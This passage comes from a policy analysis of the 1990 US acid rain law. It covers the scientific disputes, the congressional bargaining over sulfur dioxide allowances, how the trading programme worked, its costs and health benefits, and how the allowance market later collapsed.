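Harm to lakes was the strongest part of the case. *Atmosphere-Biosphere Interactions* (1981), by a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, described acid rain as an important environmental problem. Critics dismissed the report as biased, although it had passed the academy's usual review. Later, even the most reassuring official summary of the decade acknowledged that acid rain had acidified some lakes, though it disputed how many and whether more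 would become acidic.

Nobody could say with confidence how much a given cut in emissions would help. A 1983 report from the National Academies examined whether the relationship between emissions and acid deposition was strongly nonlinear. If the substances that react with sulfur dioxide in the air are scarce, some of the gas never turns into acid, and halving emissions might reduce the acid by much less than half. There was little data to test this. According to the National Academies, only one site in North America had a reasonably reliable record as long as 18 years.

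It was even harder to say which power plant had damaged which lake. The atmospheric chemist Stephen Schwartz wrote in *Acid Deposition* (1989) that credible relations between sources and the places they affected were "not yet at hand" for whole regions, and concluded that governments should base their near-term strategy on other considerations. Congress could set a national cap on emissions without first proving how much each plant in Ohio contributed to the damage in each lake in New York.

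The other large uncertainty was the cause of forest damage. Trees were dying on some eastern mountains, but drought, insects, disease and ground-level ozone can also kill trees, and researchers disagreed about how much acid rain contributed.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1984), Congress's auditor, concluded that science alone could not show whether to start controlling acid rain or wait until it was better understood. Politicians had to weigh the risk of avoidable environmental damage against the risk of spending money on unnecessary controls.

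### The White House panel and its disputed report

President Reagan's own advisers recommended action in 1983. The year before, his science adviser, George Keyworth, had commissioned a panel to review the work of joint American and Canadian research groups on acid rain. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the panel. Its members included Likens and the ozone researcher Sherwood Rowland, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, a book about the episode.

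In June 1983 the panel warned that damage might become irreversible if governments waited for definite knowledge. The Harvard Crimson's *An Acid Reign* reported that the panel called for steps "now" towards "meaningful reductions" in sulfur emissions, starting with the most cost-effective steps. The panel acknowledged that the science was incomplete and did not say how large the cuts should be, according to the trade journal article *Flurry of reports call for action to fight acid rain*.

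That September, Likens led a group of scientists who briefed Reagan and his cabinet. According to Likens, the White House budget director announced the following January that controls would be too expensive and that the government would study the problem instead.

The panel's final report came out later in 1984 and is still disputed. The historians Oreskes and Conway (2010), in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports*, cite White House documents and Nierenberg's own papers to argue that he worked with the White House to weaken it. According to Kastens (2011), in *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*, panel members quoted in the historians' book *Merchants of Doubt* say that he softened the executive summary without their knowledge after they had approved it. Kastens, who had been a doctoral student at Scripps when Nierenberg was its director, found the historians' case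 "pretty compelling". In an appendix to the report, the physicist Fred Singer, the only member whom the White House had chosen directly, argued that there was not yet enough evidence to justify government action.

One of Nierenberg's children replied in a comment on Kastens's article that the panel had publicly called for immediate sulfur cuts a year before the argument over the summary, and that the final report "unequivocally" called for them too. Oreskes and Conway object that the newspaper quotation the family uses as evidence is about the interim report.

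Their documents may well show that someone weakened the summary, but this cannot explain why the White House originally refused to act. The administration received a clear recommendation in June 1983 and rejected it in January 1984, months before the argument over the final text. At most, the softer version made that decision easier to defend.

### A $600 million research programme

The study that the administration preferred, the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), was already under way. President Carter had proposed it in August 1979, and Congress had authorised it the next year. The agencies that ran it included the Departments of the Interior and Energy, the Forest Service, NOAA and the EPA. Its annual budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, according to the National Academies, and by the end of 1990 it had spent about $600 million.

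The U.S. Code required NAPAP to make "periodic recommendations to the Congress" and to government agencies, as well as to do research. But GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) found that NAPAP's first major assessment was late because managers had underestimated the time and staff they needed to review it. It also found that the programme had reduced its work on economic effects, which members of Congress needed to compare the costs and benefits of competing bills.

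The summary of the September 1987 interim assessment gave the impression that there was little to worry about, according to *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, an article in *Science*. It reported that acid rain had little or no effect on crops and forests, though ground-level ozone might be a serious problem for them. It also reported few acidified lakes and predicted no significant further acidification in the Northeast. Environmental groups attacked the assessment as a political product of the Reagan administration. Canada's environment minister, Tom McMillan, said its conclusions were out of step with current research, according to *NAPAP releases interim assessment*.

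Later research supported the critics on forests. NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*, written some years after the law passed, states that scientists had "clearly demonstrated" harm to sensitive forests as well as to lakes and streams. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, describes a study that linked acid deposition to the decline of red spruce across the eastern United States and sugar maple in parts of Pennsylvania. The same study found that at least 41% of lakes in the Adirondack region were acidic all the time or in episodes.

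### Did the research inform the law or delay it?

NAPAP's final assessment came too late to shape the bill. President Bush announced his proposal in June 1989 and agreed the main terms with Senate leaders in March 1990. In *Acid Rain*, Kulp, the programme's former research director, still expected the final documents to come out during 1990.

People drew very different lessons from NAPAP. Johnson, in *Confronting Acid Rain*, presents it as a model of cooperation between science and government, with the 1990 law as its legacy. According to Reason's *Acid Test* (1992), Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the study, complained that Congress ignored its finding that acid rain was a nuisance and not a catastrophe. Joskow and Schmalensee write that the programme had "no visible effect" on the legislative debates in 1990. They mention two explanations others had offered: NAPAP concentrated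 on good science rather than on the questions policymakers were asking, and environmental groups did not support it.

Joskow and Schmalensee's judgement carries the most weight because Schmalensee helped prepare the Bush proposal and took part in the negotiations with the Senate. Johnson's version relies mainly on evidence that the law came after the research.

Joskow and Schmalensee mention in a footnote that NAPAP did make one practical contribution, by compiling unusually good data on power plants' 1985 emissions. Congress used that year's emission rates to work out how many allowances each plant would receive from 2000.

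The programme also gave opponents of controls a respectable reason to wait. The ten-year study was expected to provide answers around 1990, and the administration used the need for more research to justify doing nothing in 1984. But there is little sign that the key opponents were waiting for the results, and they had other reasons to object. Bush changed the government's position before the final assessment was finished, telling Congress in February 1989 that "the time for study alone has passed".

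### Who would pay for the cuts?

The states differed enormously in how much sulfur dioxide their power plants emitted. Joskow and Schmalensee give these figures for the mid-1980s:

| State | Pounds per resident per year | Thousand tons per year |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 1,030 | 963 |
| Indiana | 551 | 1,520 |
| Ohio | 426 | 2,303 |
| New York | 45 | 397 |
| Maine | 21 | 12 |
| Vermont | 0.6 | 0.2 |

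Earlier laws had made these differences worse. From 1971, new coal plants had to meet a strict emission standard that did not apply to existing ones, which gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running. In 1985, 83% of power plants' sulfur emissions came from units that did not meet the 1971 standard.

A 1977 law then required new coal plants to install scrubbers, equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. This protected miners of high-sulfur coal in Appalachia and the Midwest, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway gained much less from cleaner coal. The cost fell mainly on western states, which were growing fast and building new plants near their own low-sulfur coal.

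Members of Congress proposed many acid rain bills in the 1980s, generally to cut annual emissions by 6 to 12 million tons. Because the dirtiest plants were in a few Midwestern states, electricity prices there would have risen sharply. Some bills would have spread the cost through a national tax on electricity. But western and northeastern states did not want to pay for the Midwest's cleanup and opposed any new requirement for scrubbers. Midwestern and Appalachian states generally opposed all new controls. Even members who wanted to reduce acid rain could not agree on who should pay.

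A few people in powerful positions could block a bill in any case. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981. He blocked every bill to amend the Clean Air Act, mainly because any of them would probably have brought in stricter exhaust standards for cars.

The main obstacle in the Senate was Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader. His state had the highest emissions per person in the country and also mined high-sulfur coal for plants elsewhere. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1986, so Byrd could decide what reached the floor only in 1987 and 1988, although Joskow and Schmalensee refer to him as the majority leader who blocked legislation. Reagan opposed new environmental regulation throughout his presidency.

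### What changed in 1988 and 1989

The public became much more willing to pay for a cleaner environment. In 1981, 45% of Americans polled agreed that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost", and by 1989 the figure was 80%. The coal industry was also losing political influence. Employment in eastern coal mines fell by 43% between 1980 and 1990, to about 115,000, as output of high-sulfur coal dropped and each miner produced more.

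The environment became a major issue in the 1988 presidential election. The Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, attacked George Bush's record as vice president, and Bush promised to be "the Environmental President". Rothschild believes Dukakis forced Bush to break with Reagan on the environment. She adds that congressional hearings on global warming that summer made acid rain look easier to solve by comparison.

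When Congress met in 1989, George Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Mitchell came from Maine, which is downwind of the Midwest, and had long campaigned for acid rain controls. Byrd no longer set the Senate's agenda, but he still had plenty of influence as the new chairman of the Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending.

Bush had also said he wanted to look "to the marketplace" for environmental solutions, and two proposals from 1988 fit that approach. Project 88, a study sponsored by Senators Tim Wirth, a Democrat, and John Heinz, a Republican, recommended market-based policies for various environmental problems. EDF circulated a detailed plan to cut sulfur dioxide by 12 million tons a year using tradable permits. Officials began drafting legislation before Bush's inauguration and relied heavily on the EDF plan, though some doubted it would work and thought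 its cuts too deep. The officials hoped EDF's support would protect the idea from other environmental groups, many of which distrusted markets.

The expected savings from trading were too small to explain the whole change. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, wrote in EPA Journal in early 1991 that trading would lower compliance costs by $1 billion. Bush's full proposed clean air bill, which also covered smog and toxic chemicals, would cost an estimated $14–19 billion a year.

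### The deal in the Senate and the vote on miners

The Senate's environment committee was sympathetic to acid rain legislation. Five of its 16 members were New Englanders, and none came from the states with the highest emissions. In November 1989 the committee approved a bill by 15 votes to 1, but Bush threatened to veto it as too expensive, and other senators disliked it.

Mitchell responded by moving the negotiations behind closed doors. From early February 1990, senators and administration officials rewrote the bill in sessions that any senator could attend, and they announced an agreement in early March. In one compromise, they moved the first round of cuts up from 1996 to 1995 and offset the extra reduction with 3.5 million bonus allowances for utilities that installed scrubbers. The bonuses encouraged plants to keep burning high-sulfur coal, which helped the miners who produced it.

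Byrd wanted more for the miners, so he proposed an amendment to give generous payments to those who lost their jobs because of the law. Senate Democrats voted for it by 38 to 16 against their leader's wishes, but it failed by one vote.

Some of the amendment's support came from senators who probably wanted to kill the clean air bill. Thad Cochran of Mississippi and James McClure of Idaho had no high-sulfur miners to represent and ranked near the bottom of the Senate on labour and environmental issues, but they voted for the payments. Bush had threatened to veto any bill that included them, and Joskow and Schmalensee think the two senators hoped to provoke that veto. Steve Symms, Idaho's other senator, nearly joined them before colleagues talked him out of it in the last minute of voting. His vote would have passed the amendment, and the bill might then have died.

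The Senate passed its bill by 89 votes to 11 and the House passed its version by 401 to 21, according to the EPA. These margins overstate support for the sulfur cap, because members voted on a package that also covered smog and toxic chemicals, with no separate vote on acid rain. A joint committee reconciled the two bills between July and October. It based the acid rain provisions mainly on the Senate's bill, and both chambers approved the result by large majorities. Displaced workers got a much smaller programme of up to $250 million, of which the government had spent less than $29 million by May 1995.

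Dingell's committee had handled the House bill. Joskow and Schmalensee do not explain in detail why he stopped blocking legislation, but a likely reason is that the president and the Senate leader now backed a bill, so he could do more for Michigan by shaping it than by trying to stop it.

### How Congress gave out the allowances

People expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year. The basic formula for sharing them out was simple, but Congress added about 30 special provisions for the period from 2000. Many described their beneficiaries without naming them:

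| Description in the law | Who benefited |
|---|---|
| Small, old plants in a system with fewer than 78,000 customers | Springfield, Missouri |
| Large plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, in a state that met federal air standards everywhere | North Dakota |
| Plants in states with over 25% population growth in 1980–88 and a very large generating capacity | Florida |
| A utility supplying electricity, steam and gas to a city and one neighbouring county | Consolidated Edison, New York |

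Quentin Burdick, who chaired the Senate environment committee, came from North Dakota. Dingell appears to have obtained a similar favour for Detroit Edison. But Springfield's representative was a first-term Republican who did not sit on Dingell's committee. Florida had little formal power over the bill, though both parties cared about its coming election for governor. Republican leaders insisted on one of Florida's provisions so that Senator Connie Mack could take credit for it.

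These favours did little damage to the environmental goal because a clause that negotiators called the ratchet scaled almost all allocations down to fit a fixed total. The provisions for basic allowances from 2000 added up to 9.88 million a year, but the limit was 8.90 million, so a utility entitled to 10,000 on paper received about 9,000. Each new favour therefore left the cap unchanged and came mostly out of other utilities' allowances. The favours were also larger than most negotiators had realised. They had expected the ratchet to reduce allocations by less than 5%, but the EPA calculated in 1992 that the reduction was about 9.6%.

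Free allowances favored the states with the dirtiest plants mainly at first, so the common claim that Congress used them to win those states' support is only partly true. For 1995–1999, plants in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year, which compensated them without an electricity tax. But from 2000, high-emission states generally did worse than they would have under several simpler formulas. Ten of them shared a bonus of 50,000 allowances a year, while low-emission states could claim from a pool of 125,000. Low-emission states outnumbered high-emission ones and so had more votes in the Senate.

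Joskow and Schmalensee tested several explanations for the pattern. Large swing states in the 1988 election, large states with close races for governor, and states whose representatives held leading positions on Dingell's committee tended to do better from 2000. Most other committee posts made no measurable difference. Joskow and Schmalensee could not tell which kinds of political strength mattered most, because there were only 48 states and many overlapping influences.

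They also found that the final allocation would probably have won if Congress had voted between it and simpler ones. No such votes took place, so this shows only that the deal was hard to overturn. Both economists had a part in the programme, and Joskow later advised the EPA on the rules for carrying it out. Still, they describe the bargaining frankly and found no simple theory that explained it.

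### Canada's part in the law

Canada suffered much of the damage but had no vote in Congress. More pollution crossed the border going north than south, so the United States would have to pay for most of the cleanup. In a 1984 booklet, *The Acid Rain Story*, Environment Canada argued that independent reviewers in both countries had called for action on the evidence already available. Joskow and Schmalensee consider Canadian objections an especially important reason acid rain became a political issue in the United States after 1977.

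Canadian pressure does not explain the law's timing, however, because it continued throughout the decade that legislation stalled. In March 1991, four months after Bush signed the Amendments, he and Prime Minister Brian Mulroney signed an Air Quality Agreement. It committed the United States to sulfur cuts that Title IV already required, and Canada accepted limits of its own. With ozone, by contrast, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol before Congress wrote a CFC phase-out into law.

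### Science, leadership and bargaining

By 1983 scientists broadly agreed about the damage to lakes, and a White House panel had recommended cutting emissions. Congress took seven more years to act, so scientific agreement was not enough. The change of leaders in 1989 fits the timing much better. But public opinion had shifted over the same years and probably influenced Bush's campaign promises, so it is hard to say how much Bush and Mitchell achieved by themselves.

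The science still mattered, because until researchers traced the acid to distant smokestacks, people in Maine and New York had no reason to blame power plants in Ohio for lakes without fish. The evidence gave northeastern politicians a specific demand, which Mitchell could pursue once he controlled the Senate's agenda.

Congress knew less about the full benefits of cutting sulfur. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that the government "did the right thing for the wrong reason", because most of the benefit turned out to be to human health rather than to lakes and forests.

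Emissions trading probably did more to win over the White House than to win votes in Congress. It matched Bush's preference for markets and let him support large cuts at a lower cost. Some earlier bills that also gave states flexibility in how they reduced emissions had failed under Reagan. The harder arguments in Congress were about scrubbers, miners and each state's share of the allowances. Because the cap fixed the total number of allowances, negotiators could settle many of those arguments by dividing them up, without weakening the overall limit.

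## How did sulfur dioxide trading work, and what did it achieve?

Sulfur dioxide emissions from American power plants fell by more than a third between 1990 and 2004, and the cuts cost much less than industry had forecast. Trading explains only part of the saving, because low-sulfur coal from the West was getting cheaper for unrelated reasons. Lakes and forests, which the law was mainly meant to protect, recovered slowly. Most of the measured benefit came from fewer deaths caused by fine particles in the air.

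### How a national cap reached each power plant

In the first phase, from 1995, Title IV covered 263 generating units at the 110 dirtiest plants. In the second, from 2000, it covered almost every unit in the country that burned fossil fuel and had a capacity above 25 megawatts. The yearly routine was the same in both phases:

1. The EPA credits each unit with its free allowances. It issues them about 30 years ahead, and an EPA calendar set July 2025 as the deadline for recording those for 2055.
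2. Monitors in the smokestack measure the unit's emissions continuously.
3. The owner chooses whether to cut emissions, buy more allowances, sell spare ones or bank them, which means saving them for a later year. Owners cannot borrow from future years.
4. After the year ends, the EPA deducts one allowance for each ton emitted.
5. An owner without enough allowances pays the penalty and makes up the shortfall the next year.

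The penalty, originally $2,000 a ton, rises with inflation and was about $5,050 for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025). The system depends on regulators being able to measure each plant's emissions, and permits for AI would also need to be based on a quantity regulators can measure.

Analysts usually give the cap from 2000 as 8.95 million tons a year, which is the basic 8.90 million plus 50,000 bonus allowances for ten high-emission states. The EPA holds back 2.8% of allowances for a yearly auction, which gives the market a public price and lets new plants buy what they need. Environmental groups can also bid. Denny Ellerman, who led a long-running study of the programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains in *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits* (2003) that the auction money goes back to the owners whose allowances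 the EPA withheld.

Congress could have auctioned all the allowances and used the revenue to cut other taxes, but utilities would have fought this. Schmalensee and Stavins add that in 1990 regulators based electricity prices on utilities' costs, so policymakers expected customers rather than shareholders to gain from the free allowances.

### A worked example

Suppose two plants emit 10,000 tons each and the law requires them to halve their combined total. Plant A can cut emissions for $200 a ton, but Plant B has to pay $600.

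| | Plant A | Plant B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 5,000 tons, $1.0 million | 5,000 tons, $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Cuts after trading | 8,000 tons, $1.6 million | 2,000 tons, $1.2 million | $2.8 million |

The plants remove 10,000 tons in both cases, but trading saves $1.2 million. Nobody has to order Plant A to do the extra work, because it can sell the allowances it doesn't need. If each plant receives 5,000 allowances, Plant A has 3,000 to spare and Plant B needs 3,000 more. At $400 per allowance, Plant B pays Plant A $1.2 million. Plant A's net cost falls from $1.0 million to $0.4 million and Plant B's from $3.0 million to $2.4 million, so each saves $600,000.

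The example assumes that Plant A cannot cut more than 8,000 tons at $200 a ton. In practice, each additional ton usually costs more to cut than the last, and plants keep trading until cutting one more ton would cost about the same at every plant.

The initial allocation of allowances affects who pays for the cuts but, if trading is easy, it doesn't affect where they happen. If Congress had given Plant A 7,000 allowances and Plant B only 3,000, Plant B would have bought 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both plants would have made the same cuts as before, at the same total cost. So the bargaining in Congress over allowances did not have to make the cleanup much more expensive.

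### Emissions and compliance

Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36%, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25%. Schmalensee and Stavins report that emissions reached the target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and had dropped to 5.1 million by 2010. By 2022 they were 852,000 tons, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024). Much of the later decline came from stricter rules and changes in the power industry rather than from Title IV.

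Many of the first cuts came early because utilities could bank allowances. They knew that allowances would become scarcer in 2000, so they cut emissions while it was cheap and saved the allowances they didn't need. Ellerman calculates in *Are cap-and-trade programs more environmentally effective than conventional regulation?* (2003) that during the first phase plants cut emissions by twice as much as the cap required. The cuts grew from 3.9 million tons in 1995 to 6.9 million in 2002.

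Plants could then use their banked allowances to cut emissions more gradually when the second phase began. Ellerman followed 375 units that had taken part in the first phase. In 2000 their allocation fell by 53%, from 1.85 to 0.87 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of fuel, but their average emission rate fell by only 10%. These units had banked 1.8 million allowances in 1999 and used 1.5 million banked allowances in 2000.

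Almost every plant complied. In 2000, plants emitted over 10 million tons of sulfur dioxide, and only 54 tons were not covered by allowances. Ellerman puts the following year's shortfall at 11 tons. In 2022, every facility held enough allowances, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2023).

Ellerman argues that the more unusual achievement was the absence of exemptions. Under ordinary rules, a plant with unusually high costs asks the regulator for leniency, but a plant with low costs never asks for a stricter limit, so every exception weakens the rule. Under Title IV, a plant with high costs could buy allowances instead, which was quicker and more certain than petitioning the EPA.

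### Why the cuts cost less than forecast

In 1997 Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, noted that industry had once projected a price of $1,500 per allowance, but allowances were selling for less than $100. Officials presented the gap as proof that trading worked.

Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) reject that argument in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*. A low price may only mean that cutting sulfur had become cheaper, with or without a market. The early forecasts also generally described the second phase, when limits would be tighter, so comparing them directly with 1997 prices was misleading.

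Carlson and colleagues used data from 1985 to 1994 to estimate what it cost power plants to remove one more ton of sulfur dioxide by switching to cleaner coal. Over the decade before 1995, technical improvements lowered this cost by almost $50 a ton, and cheaper fuel lowered it by about $200.

Much of the change in fuel costs came from the railroads. The Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana has low-sulfur coal that is cheap to mine, but most coal-fired plants are far to the east. A federal commission set rail freight rates until laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. The average cost of shipping this coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Engineers also found inexpensive ways to burn the coal in boilers designed for eastern coal. Gerking and Hamilton (2008) found that lower freight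 rates and power plants' strong response to lower prices were major reasons its use grew.

Emissions from the first-phase units therefore began to fall years before the programme started. *Why Are Allowance Prices So Low?* (Ellerman and Montero, 1996) attributes the decline between 1985 and 1993 mainly to rail rates, and concludes that allowances were cheaper than expected because there was less sulfur left to remove. By 1994 these units' total emissions were already no higher than the cap due to take effect in 1995, according to an account of the research from MIT.

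But emissions then fell by almost 4 million tons in 1995, and the MIT researchers attribute most of that drop to Title IV. Utilities could bank allowances, so they had a reason to cut emissions well below a cap they could already meet. The researchers credit railroad deregulation with about a third of the reductions in the early years and the trading programme with the rest.

Schmalensee and Stavins give this breakdown of how the 263 units complied:

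| Main method | Share of units | Share of emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to low-sulfur coal or blending it in | 52% | 59% |
| Buying allowances as well as switching coal | 32% | 9% |
| Installing scrubbers | 10% | 28% |
| Closing the unit | 3% | 2% |
| Other methods | 3% | 2% |

The 10% with scrubbers made more than a quarter of the cuts because the equipment removes most of the sulfur from a large, dirty plant's exhaust. Some owners might have chosen cheaper coal if Congress had not offered bonus allowances for scrubbers.

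### How much did trading itself save?

Economists measure the savings from trading against the law Congress might have passed instead. Carlson and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is a uniform emission rate, which would let each plant choose its own method but not trade. The other is a requirement to install scrubbers, as several failed bills of the 1980s proposed. They estimate that a least-cost programme in the second phase would save $784 million a year compared with the uniform rate, or about 43% of the uniform rate's cost, and almost $1.6 billion a year compared with compulsory scrubbers.

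These were forecasts of what a fully efficient market could achieve. The actual market was far from efficient in 1995 and 1996. Plants spent $280 million more in 1995, and $339 million more in 1996, than they needed to for the same cuts. Utilities were new to trading, and some state regulators made it easier to recover the cost of a scrubber from customers than the cost of allowances.

*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) later estimated the actual savings. The study examined 761 coal-fired units in 2002, after the second phase had begun but before utilities expected stricter rules. It used the choices these units made to build a statistical model of whether a plant would install a scrubber and where it would buy coal, then predicted what the same plants would have done under a uniform emission rate with the same total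 emissions.

Their estimate of the saving was much smaller than the forecasts, which include one from *Markets for Clean Air*, a 2000 book by Ellerman and others at MIT. All the amounts are in 1995 dollars:

| Estimate | Period | Yearly saving compared with a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | First phase | $250 million |
| *Markets for Clean Air*, forecast | First phase | $360 million |
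| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | Second phase | $784 million |
| *Markets for Clean Air*, forecast | Second phase | $1,920 million |
| Chan and colleagues, based on actual choices | 2002 | $200 million |

Chan and colleagues regard $200 million as a minimum. In 2002 the plants in their study were still using banked and purchased allowances, and they emitted 40% more than their allocation for that year would have covered. The hypothetical uniform rate was therefore lenient, which reduced the measured savings from trading. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of postponing costs by banking allowances.

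Most of the saving came from letting plants choose how to cut emissions, which a uniform emission rate would also have allowed. This let utilities use cheap western coal as it became available, although nobody had designed the programme around it. They would have missed that saving if the law had forced every plant to install a scrubber. Trading added to the savings, but probably by less than the $1 billion that the head of the EPA had predicted in 1991.

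### Health benefits and slow recovery in lakes

Sulfur dioxide also forms sulfate particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough for people to breathe deep into their lungs. During the 1990s epidemiologists found increasingly strong evidence that such particles shorten lives. When Congress passed the law, some economists expected its benefits to be about equal to its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins give much higher later estimates, in billions of 2000 dollars a year:

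| Benefit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 50–100 |
| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Clearer views in recreational areas | 2–3 |
| Clearer views in residential areas | 2–3 |
| Healthier ecosystems | 0.5 |

The estimated benefits total $59–116 billion, slightly more than the sum of the rows, and the estimated annual cost is $0.5–2 billion. Even the lowest benefit estimate is about 30 times the highest cost estimate.

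These totals depend on the value that economists assign to an avoided death and on statistical links between particle levels and death rates. At $6 million per death, the figure Chan and colleagues use, $50–100 billion corresponds to roughly 8,000 to 17,000 deaths avoided each year. Even if the benefits were a tenth of the lowest estimate, they would still exceed the costs.

Schmalensee and Stavins overstate when they call these health benefits "completely unanticipated". Senator Mitchell told the Senate in 1990 that sulfates might cause as many as 50,000 premature deaths a year, and Ellerman lists concern about fine particles among the motives for the law. But Congress had no reliable estimate of the health benefit, and acid rain remained the law's stated purpose. Scientists agreed most about the harm to lakes, which turned out to be a small part of the measured damage.

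Lakes were slow to improve because decades of acid had washed calcium and magnesium out of the surrounding soil. These minerals neutralise acid, and weathering rock replaces them only gradually. In 2001 the EPA reported that some lakes in the Adirondacks and Pennsylvania were beginning to recover their ability to neutralise acid, but that mineral levels were still falling. The Hubbard Brook Research Foundation found modest improvement in New England and no significant improvement in the Adirondacks or Catskills. The EPA expected sensitive forests to take decades more to recover after the soil did.

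Those findings came only six years after the cuts began, so they don't show how far the lakes recovered later. The economic value of recovery is also uncertain, though Schmalensee and Stavins mention at least one study suggesting that the ecosystem benefits alone exceeded the programme's costs.

### Did trading move pollution towards people?

Title IV treated every ton of sulfur dioxide the same, though a ton does more harm when emitted near a city than in a desert. Critics feared "hot spots", where plants would buy allowances and keep polluting their neighbours.

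Ellerman found that the largest cuts were where environmentalists most wanted them. Eight states in and around the Midwest made about 80% of the reductions, although they would have produced only about 60% of emissions without the programme. He explains that a scrubber is expensive to install, so its cost per ton removed is lowest at a large plant that burns high-sulfur coal and runs most of the time. Older federal and state limits on local pollution still applied, and a plant could not use allowances to exceed them.

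Trading looked less favourable when Chan and colleagues accounted for where people live. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case in which plants used only their own allocated and banked allowances, and found that trading increased health damage by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%. The plants that sold allowances were often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and the buyers were mostly in the Midwest and East.

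Chan and colleagues point out that the $2.1 billion health figure covers every plant in the programme, while the $200 million saving covers only 761 units. Subtracting one from the other therefore can't show that trading did more harm than good. For those 761 units, they found that health damage was $170 million lower under trading than under a uniform emission rate.

A programme could reduce the problem by requiring more allowances where pollution does more harm. If a ton in the East caused three times as much damage as a ton in the West, an eastern plant would need three western allowances to emit one more ton. Economists have calculated that such ratios could have increased the programme's net benefits. The ratios would also have complicated trading and given states another issue to dispute.

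### Was the cap too weak?

Curtis Moore, Republican counsel to the Senate environment committee until 1989, argues in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (2004) that the cap was too lenient and that this was the main reason utilities saved money. "It costs less to do less," he writes. The law would not take full effect until 2010, and emissions in 2001 were still 10.6 million tons. This was above the cap but legal, because plants were using banked allowances. Moore calculates that the law would cut annual emissions by at most nine million tons, not the ten million Congress had promised.

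Moore cites a report that emissions rose at 252 of about 600 power plants, causing 4,800 to 5,600 premature deaths in 2001. As he presents it, the death figure covers only plants whose emissions rose, so it doesn't measure whether trading increased deaths overall. The law itself also allowed some of the cleaner plants to emit more.

He argues that trading encouraged better railway tracks and coal-handling equipment but did little to encourage cleaner ways of generating electricity. Plant operators earned nothing under Title IV for also reducing mercury or carbon dioxide, so they chose the cheapest way to remove sulfur. Schmalensee and Stavins are more positive, citing evidence that the programme encouraged improvements in equipment and operating methods that lowered the cost of cutting emissions. Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of innovation.

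Ellerman had responded to earlier criticism from Moore in 2003. He argued that conventional rules would probably have been slower, since companies usually spend years contesting their details and seeking exemptions. Title IV produced large cuts within five years of becoming law, and Congress had deadlocked over the conventional alternatives for a decade before that. This is a good defence of trading as a method, but it doesn't address the complaint about the level of the cap.

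Moore's case is stronger on the cap. Congress had no credible estimate of how the benefits would change with deeper cuts. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, it chose a cut that was large enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfil Bush's campaign promise, and near the point where further cuts were expected to become much more expensive. Given the later health estimates, a tighter cap would very likely have been worth its cost.

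Title IV also gave the EPA no power to lower the cap when new evidence arrived, whereas the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. To require further cuts, the EPA had to use other parts of the Clean Air Act, and its attempt to do so eventually destroyed the market.

### How the market collapsed

Allowance prices were fairly stable for the programme's first decade, ranging from a low of $65 in early 1996 to a little over $200 in 1999 and 2001. President George W. Bush proposed a much lower cap in 2002, but the bill failed in 2005. The EPA then issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule to cut emissions to 70% below their 2003 level. Plants in many eastern states would have to surrender two extra allowances for each ton they emitted.

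Utilities could use banked allowances under the new rule, so the allowance price rose in anticipation and passed $1,200 in 2005. It rose further because hurricanes disrupted natural gas supplies and railway tracks from Wyoming were damaged. The price soon fell as the EPA reconsidered the rule and a court challenge became likely.

North Carolina and others sued over the rule in 2006. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that stop another state from meeting air quality standards. Unlimited trading could not guarantee this, because an upwind plant could buy allowances and keep polluting. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule stand temporarily while the EPA wrote a replacement.

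The replacement, issued in 2011, set separate limits for each state and restricted trading between states. Plants had to meet these tighter limits whether or not they held old allowances, so few had reason to buy them. At the 2012 auction, an allowance for immediate use cost 56 cents. In 2025, a single bidder bought all 250,000 on offer for one cent each, according to EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025). Nobody bid in March 2026 (EPA, *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 2026).

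The programme is still in force. In 2023 it covered 3,236 units at 1,135 plants, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024), and many of them must also meet the newer state limits. But emissions are now around a tenth of the 1990 law's cap, so the cap no longer forces anyone to reduce them.

The cap also cannot prevent a moderate increase, because emissions could rise more than tenfold from their 2025 level before reaching it. The journalist Sean Reilly (2026) reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that sulfur dioxide from coal-fired plants rose by 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons. Experts he interviewed attributed the rise largely to growing demand for electricity, at a time when the Trump administration was keeping old coal plants open and relaxing other pollution rules.

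### Allowances and a tax for CFCs

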